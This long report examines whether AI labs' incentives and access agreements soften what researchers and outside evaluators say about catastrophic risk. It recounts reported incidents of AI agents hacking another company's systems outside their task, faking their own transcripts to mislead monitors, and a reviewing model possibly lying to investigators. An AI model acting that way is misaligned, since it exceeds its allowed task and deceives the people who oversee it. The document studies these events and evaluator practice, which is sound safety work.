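The pattern rests on only a few cases, mostly from different companies. Hubinger and Marks spoke at Anthropic, where the chief executive himself talks about catastrophe, while the dismissals happened at OpenAI. What Gao and Carroll said suggests that OpenAI also tolerated blunt opinions, but their comments appeared beside a letter that OpenAI supported. None of these cases shows how Anthropic would treat an employee it accused of sharing too much with an evaluator.

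If the pattern holds, labs allow the kind of speech that is easiest to dismiss. A sceptic can call Hubinger's 10% a guess, and Hinton has said as much about all such numbers. It is much harder to dismiss a detailed account of what hundreds of AI agents did when they broke into another company. In Morris's model, advisers who can prove what they saw lose less trust when they give a warning, so a researcher who wants officials to believe her needs evidence more than permission to state her p(doom). Companies have decent reasons to guard such evidence, because it can help competitors and hackers. OpenAI had also invited METR in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. But the company decides what evidence to release, which is partly why it can be relaxed about its employees' opinions.

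### Old beliefs or new evidence?

The wave of blunt statements seems to have come both from researchers finally admitting what they had long believed and from events making them more worried.

Benton supports the first explanation when he writes that these were not fringe views inside the companies, as does Coxon, who insisted that the fear was sincere and not a marketing stunt. But not everyone who spoke most bluntly had been hiding their views. Soares had remarked in 2025 that Hubinger could apparently say such things and keep his job at Anthropic. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI, causing extinction or something similarly severe. But the survey question set no deadline, while Hubinger was talking about a single decade, so his estimate is much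 more alarming.

Others said they had changed their minds. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. One OpenAI employee wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than people thought. According to Huxiu, Altman said the July break-in was the first safety incident he had felt physically.

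The break-in can't explain all of the change, because some of it came earlier. About two weeks before the July letter, and so before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an international body with the power to slow the whole industry. Anthropic had published research in June that pointed the same way.

The break-in gave people a new reason to worry and made it easier to say so. In 2025 Nanda had expected a lab's internal culture to become easier to change as AI grew scarier. Marks cited the recent hacks in his posts, and someone who can point to an event everybody has heard of doesn't have to stake her reputation on her own judgement. Yudkowsky had argued that nothing would ever make it socially safe to worry about AGI. The break-in came closer to doing so than he expected, although many people had already spoken before it happened,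 as Grace would have predicted.

### When the boss agrees

The chief executives' statements also made it less risky for staff to speak out. The day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the "need" to pace AI with White House officials, and that pacing it was in everyone's interest. An employee who called for slower progress in August 2026 was therefore agreeing with her company, whereas in 2025 she would have been contradicting it.

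Soares had hoped that frank researchers would make it safer for lab heads to speak. In 2026 the order was largely reversed. Hassabis made his proposal, Amodei signed alongside his staff, and the starkest posts by serving employees came six weeks later. Agreement with the boss also reveals less about employees' own views than dissent does. Some may have signed mainly because their managers had, like the people who join a revolution late in Kuran's account.

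The executives endorsed a slowdown for everybody. The signatories wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the companies behaved accordingly. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated what their models had done. But according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after endorsing the letter, it had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

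So an employee may still face repercussions for saying that her own lab should stop while the others continue. The September posts did not test this, because Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best and Coxon had already resigned.

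## Does dependence on access to models soften outside evaluators' findings?

An outside evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research can test a released model as any customer can. The evaluator needs the lab's permission to examine a model before release or to read its full reasoning, and the lab can refuse or narrow that permission next time. Testing a finished model is a poor substitute. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

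### What access agreements cover

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under early confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the labs, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and it asked people not to call this work an audit.

Labs now offer outside evaluators more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some testers, a direct view of a model's reasoning. In return, evaluators keep the lab's information confidential and often let the lab read their text before publication. In August 2025 METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Labs also publish some results themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's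 *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant".

Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff refer to an unreleased model by a codename, and only the researchers evaluating it can see what it writes. These rules probably make labs more willing to share, but they may also prevent a colleague who thinks a conclusion sounds too mild from checking it.

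METR has gone furthest in removing financial dependence. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier lab employees. However, it does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that labs charge for.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce, November 2026) describes one of the most detailed public agreements. Transluce, a nonprofit, will send staff to OpenAI for six weeks to assess OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee. It must approve each person Transluce sends, decides on requests for further access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce otherwise controls the text and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined.

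### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in is a good test of how such terms affect a finding, because the subject was embarrassing and the investigators described their conditions at length. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned in six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist of Redwood Research. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

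OpenAI had planned for two days. It first gave the team about 80 transcripts of its agents' activity, then about 200 more, and the team warned in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions. The team proposed a much broader set of data but offered to continue without it if it could describe the gap, and OpenAI accepted the offer. During a second visit, the team found that the transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack, and OpenAI's check put the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts and invited the team back again.

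On its third visit, the team discovered that agents had learned to fake parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small tests. A report based on the original two days would have missed this. The team was free to report the gap in its data, which may have given OpenAI a reason to fill it, although the company may simply have wanted a better investigation.

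The published findings were harsh. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

The team could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were complete as logged, though they saw no sign that the company had tampered with them. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review it, a model that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and the team could not rule out that it had lied to them.

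### Redaction by the lab

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. The team's private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

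No lab is publicly known to have removed an alarming conclusion from an evaluator's report. Such a removal could be hard to spot, so it matters whether the evaluator has the right to describe its effect. Apollo Research has this right under its latest agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic went further in 2025, when it let METR read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models and comment publicly on the redactions.

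Transluce accepted a more serious restriction, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks of losing control of AI may arise from such models. A frightening result about one of them would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

### Self-restraint by the evaluator

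Wijk and colleagues also admitted to some self-restraint in a footnote. They wrote that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a bad experience might discourage labs from inviting outsiders again. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stood by their substantive claims, but OpenAI's comments also led them to change emphasis and tone.

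This is unusually direct evidence that dependence affects what evaluators write, but readers can't compare the drafts, so the size of the effect is unknown. The published text thanks OpenAI several times and calls the exercise an "excellent precedent". That may be fair, since few companies would have let outsiders in during a crisis. The footnote also describes a reasonable motive, since an evaluator who gets one harsh sentence published but loses access to the next ten incidents may leave the public worse informed.

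Other evidence suggests that evaluators can criticise labs and keep working with them. Before the August investigation, METR had documented dozens of cases of AI agents misbehaving at all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, safety researchers who had helped it with the investigation warned publicly that the model's design could make similar investigations harder. OpenAI still signed a new agreement with METR in November.

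Evidence from pollution audits is less comforting. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited them. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard. The experiment changed several things at once, and METR takes no fee from labs, so the result may overstate the risk for AI evaluations. But labs still choose who evaluates them, as the Gujarat factories did.

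A lab's power to choose its evaluators could soften the published record even if every evaluator wrote what she thought. Suppose six equally honest evaluators examine a model and three find it alarming. If the lab then renews its agreements with the three calm evaluators and only one of the alarmed ones, three of the four evaluators with access next year will be people who were calm about the last model. There is no public case of a lab dropping an evaluator over a harsh finding, but a lab needn't explain why it has chosen someone else.

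### A scope that leaves out the alarming question

The clearest limits on the August investigation were in its scope. OpenAI chose the dates, and the team agreed to answer seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had requested the one about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. That question was sensible, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets could not be broken into by the permitted method, which pushed agents toward cheating.

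The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the break-in was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Someone estimating the chance of losing control of AI would probably care more about these topics than about the exact sequence of the attack.

Evidence found soon after the audit showed what a narrow scope could miss. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, left over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The website was public. Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, and asked whether the company had denied the investigators any information.

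OpenAI had disclosed some of what fell outside the scope. Its staff had already told a security conference that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and had gone on to compromise the company's own systems. Three people with a few days on site could hardly have covered all of this. Still, one reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* refused to call the work independent in any sense, because future access and free tokens depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another thought it much better than having only the company's account. Both judgements seem reasonable, since the team's findings look reliable but OpenAI had a large say in what the team investigated.

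### Testers without an agreement

Many academics and independent testers have no agreement with a lab and use ordinary accounts. A lab's terms of service often forbid things testers need to do, such as bypassing a model's safeguards, so the lab can suspend their accounts. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen's account after he showed that its image model reproduced film characters. Testers who fear suspension may avoid the tests most likely to produce alarming results.

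*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Companies would also protect these testers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vet the testers or by giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Protecting accounts is harder, because a researcher checking whether a model will help make a pathogen types much the same requests as someone who wants to make one.

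OpenAI and Anthropic give some researchers free credits and pay people who report certain ways round their safeguards. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such reward schemes, published a standard safe-harbour promise that AI companies can adopt. But a lab that picks the researchers or limits the topics keeps much of the control that Longpre and colleagues wanted it to give up. No frontier lab appears to have promised that all good-faith testers will keep their accounts. In 2024 US copyright officials declined to create a legal exemption for this kind of research, partly because they thought the obstacles were companies' terms, not copyright law.

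### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. After OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had dealt with METR, Korbak and colleagues worried that the company would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or greatly reduce outside evaluators' access.

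OpenAI continued the work, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, as its first embedded assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested, however, and Transluce said its own was "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the pledge.

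Working inside a lab should give evaluators better evidence. In August, the team understood more each time it returned to OpenAI's offices, and it learned of the faked transcripts only on the last visit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a much longer stay, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will set its own priorities within an agreed part of OpenAI's largest training run of its kind.

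But evaluators who work inside a lab also have more access to lose. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second. Evaluators may also come to like the people whose work they judge, as lab employees do.

The terms also limit how evaluators can use informal conversations. Apollo Research, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation requirement guards against misquotation, but it also gives OpenAI a chance to delay or blunt an employee's warning.

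Embedding evaluators in a company will probably give them more evidence and make them more dependent on the company. OpenAI's promise that evaluators can report its refusals should limit the harm and will give outsiders something to check. If Transluce's report lists several refused requests and explains which conclusions the refusals weakened, that will be a good sign of candour. A short list would be harder to interpret, because Transluce might have asked only for what it expected to get.

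### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't need a lab's money or free tokens, but it may still need the lab's permission to test an unreleased model. Neither the UK's AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart has a general legal power to demand one. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes such access as something Altman chose to offer. When the British institute published test results for five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colours, so readers could not tell which company's safeguards had failed. The institute also helps fund METR, giving it income that doesn't depend on labs.

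Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to demand access to the most capable general-purpose models, including their source code, and to fine companies that refuse. It can appoint independent experts to test the models, and METR already advises its AI Office under a small contract. Blumenthal wants the United States to make independent audits compulsory too. If the Commission's experts reached harsher conclusions than evaluators invited by the companies about the same models, that would be much better evidence of softening than any available now.

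## Did researchers tone down catastrophic risk to be accepted in machine learning?

Before AI companies could offer large salaries and access to unreleased models, researchers who worried about catastrophe mostly needed the respect of other machine-learning researchers. Researchers changed how they wrote about the risk more than once between 2014 and 2022, and one of them has since said he held back because of his readers.

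### The reaction to *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could pursue badly chosen goals so effectively that nobody could stop it. The book sold well and Elon Musk recommended it, but many people who built AI systems thought the idea far-fetched. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

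In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American association of AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, a quarter said never and about two-thirds said more than 25 years away. One called Bostrom a professional scaremonger. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, and Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had asked only about timing, and that a danger decades away can still be serious. A young researcher who agreed with Bostrom could expect ridicule as well as disagreement.

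An open letter in January 2015 showed that AI risk could win wide support when described in milder language. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls". It did not mention extinction, and thousands of people signed it.

### A robot that cleans offices

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave superintelligence only a few sentences. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was then at Google, and his five co-authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper was about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and its main example was a robot that cleans offices. If the robot earned a reward whenever it saw no mess, it might switch off its own camera, a problem the paper called reward hacking. It might also knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter,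 or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while learning to use mops. The other two problems were how to supervise a robot when people can't check everything it does, and how to stop it failing when it moves from an office to a factory.

Public discussion had focused on superintelligent agents with the wrong goals. Amodei and colleagues explained their more modest examples by arguing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Near the end of the paper, they placed MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford under the heading "Futurist Community" and contrasted that work with their own experiments on modern systems. They found the risk of larger accidents hard to gauge but thought it prudent to prepare, and they expected their research to help with both short-term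 and long-term risks.

Machine learning researchers and people worried about catastrophic risk were closer than this section's heading suggests. The paper's acknowledgements thank Toby Ord, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI. The Future of Life Institute, which was giving out money Musk had donated for AI safety, partly funded Paul Christiano.

It is hard to tell whether the claims in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) were deliberately moderate. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its six authors, wrote in 2022 that he had started out mostly favoring an engineering approach to safety, which starts from problems in existing systems. He had since come to think that most machine-learning researchers underrated a philosophical approach, which reasons about very advanced systems. So the paper's framing probably matched what he believed at the time. Dario Amodei,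 another author, now speaks openly about catastrophe, but he may not have held the same views in 2016, when AI was far weaker.

### Catastrophe returns as engineering

Steinhardt and John Schulman, another of the six, also worked on a follow-up, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It defined its field as research to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A long-tail risk is a rare event with very large effects. The paper's examples included the 2010 stock market flash crash, the Chernobyl meltdown, and a self-driving car that must work out how to respond to a stop sign printed on a shirt. The paper warned that future systems might learn to hide their behaviour from monitors, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. But it mentioned power-seeking, which is central to most arguments about losing control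 of AI, only in passing.

Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, was then a doctoral student at Berkeley. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post then described many of the same research areas as ways to reduce existential risk.

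Few researchers have admitted to moderating a claim as plainly as Hendrycks. In 2023 he wrote in an online comment that his p(doom) was above 80%, and that two years earlier it had been about 20%. A reader of the phrase "long-tail risks" in 2021 would probably not have guessed that the lead author's estimate was that high. Morris's model of advisers also predicts this behavior, since Hendrycks sounded calmer to the audience that was more likely to suspect him of alarmism. But he explained himself in public within a year, so his moderation was selective speech rather than misrepresentation.

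Hendrycks was describing a decision about his audience. First-hand accounts of a reviewer or editor making someone cut a passage about extinction are much harder to find. The 2016 and 2021 papers both came out as preprints, which researchers post online without peer review, so no reviewer could have insisted on the milder wording.

By June 2022 Hendrycks was willing to put existential risk in a paper's title. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) listed deception, power-seeking and AI weapons among the ways humanity could permanently lose its potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika still called the risk "often thought low probability", with some estimates in the single digits over the next century. They cited a report by Joseph Carlsmith for this. He had put the risk at about 5% by 2070 but raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. They may have missed the change.

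Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed most of their method from engineers who keep chemical plants and aircraft safe. Engineers sometimes measure reliability in "nines": a system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is a constant 1% a year, so that humanity survives for 100 years on average. Adding one nine cuts the risk to 0.1% a year and raises the average to 1,000 years. For most products, further nines eventually aren't worth the cost, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argued, in terms a reader could follow without having read Bostrom, that an existential catastrophe "cannot be tolerated even once".

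### What the vocabulary earned

Researchers in machine learning build careers largely on papers at a few large conferences, where reviewers look for a problem they can measure and a method that beats earlier ones. Suppose Lena, the invented researcher, wants to study whether a future AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. If she submits an argument for this without an experiment, the reviewers will probably reject it. If she writes about detecting unusual behaviour in an existing model, she can report a score. Hendrycks and Mazeika use this technique, anomaly detection, as their example throughout, and explain that it catches ordinary faults today and might one day catch an AI that deceives its makers.

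Words such as "robustness" and "reliability" helped researchers gain acceptance because they already belonged to respected subjects. Reviewers knew how to judge a paper on robustness, which means that a system keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it. Tenure was another reason for caution, because universities ask senior outsiders to assess candidates, and one who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction can seriously hurt a candidate's chances. Professors also have to think of their students, who will need jobs in the same field.

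Grants created incentives both for and against toning down catastrophic risk. When Hendrycks wrote the 2021 and 2022 papers, he held one fellowship from the US National Science Foundation and another from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which did not object to discussion of extinction.

Speaking openly about catastrophic risk didn't always end a career. In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger put "human existential safety" in the title of a long report on research directions, and Cambridge hired Krueger as an assistant professor the following year. But Cambridge already had a centre for the study of existential risk, so other departments may have been less welcoming.

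### What the field gained

Hendrycks defended the 2021 paper's approach in the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarises safety research. He thought the problems needed thousands of researchers, far more than the effective altruism community could supply, and he wanted over a third of the machine-learning field to work on safety. He argued that to reach that goal, safety researchers had to suggest problems that would build support step by step.

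Some evidence supports his description of the audience. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI researchers, who preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to anything philosophical.

The modest problems also turned out to matter. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated reward hacking with a cleaning robot that covers up messes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while looking for ways to get around a test. Researchers who had spent the years between studying how AI systems cheat were better prepared for this than people who had only argued about superintelligence. It is also easier for researchers to find out that they are wrong about a precise problem than about a forecast of extinction.

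### When safety work is ordinary AI work

The same approach can attract people who don't share the concern, and it can make ordinary improvements look like safety research. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for training AI on people's preferences between behaviours. It addressed one of the 2016 problems, how to supervise a system when nobody can check everything. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, which made chatbots far more useful and sped up the race that many safety researchers fear. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them can amount to making it smarter. They proposed that safety researchers report how much a method improves a model's general abilities as well as its safety.

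In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often general improvements in AI coincide with progress on safety. They define safetywashing as presenting the former as the latter. Hendrycks was the senior researcher on the team.

The team gave 26 chat models capability scores based on standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, then ranked the same models on tests that researchers use to measure safety. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and one of about zero would mean they were unrelated. A negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. For comparison, scores on the two main American college entrance tests in mathematics have a correlation of 81.5%.

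| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Fairness between groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
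| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A lab could therefore raise its scores on the first four tests just by training a bigger model. Sycophancy got worse as models improved, so reducing it required targeted work. Ren and colleagues could not find a reliable way to predict which tests would correlate with capability, and they recommend that anyone who makes a safety test publish that correlation. The criticism also applied to their own work, since Hendrycks had helped create ETHICS.

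A high correlation doesn't prove that research using a test is worthless. GPQA was designed with questions that non-experts couldn't check, so that researchers could study how people might supervise an AI that knows more than they do. A high score wasn't meant to show that a model is safe. Ren and colleagues answer that experiments of this kind don't separate safety from accuracy, and that much of the work ends up as ordinary improvement in question answering. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on what a given paper claims. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current ones.

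The study can't show motives, and a lab that advertises a better truthfulness score may believe it has made its model safer. But safetywashing is only worth doing if people respect the word "safety", so it is partly a result of the success Hendrycks had hoped for. In 2014 a researcher might have hidden an interest in safety behind ordinary machine learning, but ten years later some could gain by presenting ordinary machine learning as safety work.

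### Critics who think the field is still too speculative

Other researchers object that the field never moved far enough toward present problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe matched three problems from the 2016 paper with real cases. They concluded that the 2016 paper's terms described part of what went wrong but left out social factors, such as how organisations used a system.

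O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones that fall unequally on different people. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed people who had published AI papers, inviting almost 100,000 and analysing 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% of respondents named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

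That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Another 4% named alignment and control, which many safety researchers would count as the same worry. The question also allowed only one main worry, so someone who saw a 10% chance of extinction but expected fake videos to disrupt the next election might well have named the videos. The researchers also answered two years before the events of 2026. Still, if a typical AI researcher's main worry is misuse, we don't need a hidden motive to explain why a safety paper is about misuse.

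### What machine-learning researchers know about the argument

Severin Field's survey asked more directly about catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Of the 111 experts who responded, about two-thirds were academics. According to his summary, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (his results table gives 77%).

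The 78% who agreed with that statement don't necessarily expect a catastrophe. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of respondents seem to have agreed with both statements. Someone can think that engineers should worry about bridges collapsing and also that newspapers exaggerate how often it happens.

Many of these experts barely knew the arguments. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the figure for the AI alignment problem was 33%. This is roughly what one would expect if researchers spread safety problems through machine learning while leaving out the reasons for them, although people who work on computer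 vision may never have read a safety paper.

Field suspects that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. Field also had participants read one of four short articles, which hardly changed their opinions. Even the one with the best reviews, a passage by Stuart Russell, had no measurable effect.

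The sample is also small and uneven. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and experts interested in safety may have been more willing to answer. Most of the ten or so safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's study.

### Was the caution necessary?

Burgess (2025), in *U.S. Academics Have Freer Speech Than We Think*, argues that academics generally exaggerate how much speaking frankly will harm them, though he isn't writing about AI. He cites a 2024 survey of American faculty in which 27% said they censored themselves in academic publications, while only 1.6% said their university had disciplined them for their research. In a database of disputes over scholars' speech, he found 48 people who lost a job in 2023 and 2024, 13 of them tenured.

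He also thinks that academic careers reward risk-taking. A few papers get most of the citations, so a bold paper can be a better bet than a safe one. Suppose a safe paper would get 10 citations, and a bold one has an equal chance of getting 5 or 20. The bold paper would get 12.5 on average. By this reasoning, a professor who wrote about extinction in 2016, when the public was curious and few academics would discuss it, might have done very well.

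However, the rate of discipline may be low partly because the people most likely to get into trouble keep quiet, so it doesn't show that they could have spoken safely. People in machine learning also faced penalties that such a survey would miss, such as a rejected paper or a job offer that never came. Burgess himself warns that scholars on the job market or with a weak case for tenure are most at risk. Hendrycks was a student in 2021, so his caution made more sense than it would have for a tenured professor.

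Discussing catastrophic risk has since become less damaging to a researcher's standing. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and many leading AI professors signed it. A year later Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Krueger and others warned in *Science* that unchecked AI development could lead to human extinction. Famous scientists had the least to lose by speaking out, but they made it easier for students to cite the danger without seeming eccentric.

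Most published AI safety research is still about nearer problems. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the academic literature in 2025 and found a great deal of practical work on current systems. They took this as evidence that the field is much broader than existential risk, and it probably is. But they relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers, which would show the same pattern if researchers left out extinction to satisfy reviewers.

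### A separate world for safety research

Many safety researchers avoided sceptical reviewers by not submitting papers to them. Transformer reports that Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him that they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Speed also matters to them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

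*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes it as maturing from "pure speculation" into rigorous research, but the speculation also continued outside academia. On the forum LessWrong, researchers can discuss extinction as bluntly as they like, and readers may think less of them if they don't. This separation from academia removed one pressure to sound moderate, but it also removed critics who might have caught mistakes. According to Krueger, some established academics saw the confident claims on LessWrong and concluded that the people there knew very little.

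Academic interest has since revived. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But much of the research now takes place inside companies, where people other than the researchers decide what gets published. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. An academic can post a paper on extinction online the same day a conference rejects it, but a company employee who posts one without permission may lose her job.

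## Why do so many published estimates of catastrophe fall in the middle?

Few AI researchers have written a paper about human extinction, but thousands have estimated its probability in surveys. Their typical answer is 5% or 10%, and well-known people who are worried often say 10% to 25%. It is strange that so many estimates fall in this range, since people convinced that companies are racing to build machines nobody can control have reason to give much higher numbers, and people who think the idea is science fiction have reason to give much lower ones.

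### What the surveys found

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which was sent to about 20,000 researchers and answered by 2,778. Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. The mean was 9%, because some people gave much higher figures.

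The median had also been 5% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. But the mean fell from 14% to 9% between the two surveys, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These figures fell even as public debate became more alarmed, after ChatGPT came out and newspapers began to discuss extinction.

Fewer estimates also fall in the middle than a median of 5% suggests. In 2023, about 42% of researchers gave the worst outcome less than a 5% chance, just under half gave it between 5% and 25%, and 10% gave it 25% or more. In 2022, a quarter of researchers gave it 0%.

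Respondents also answered one of three questions that mentioned extinction more directly. Grace and her colleagues assigned the questions at random to see how much the wording mattered.

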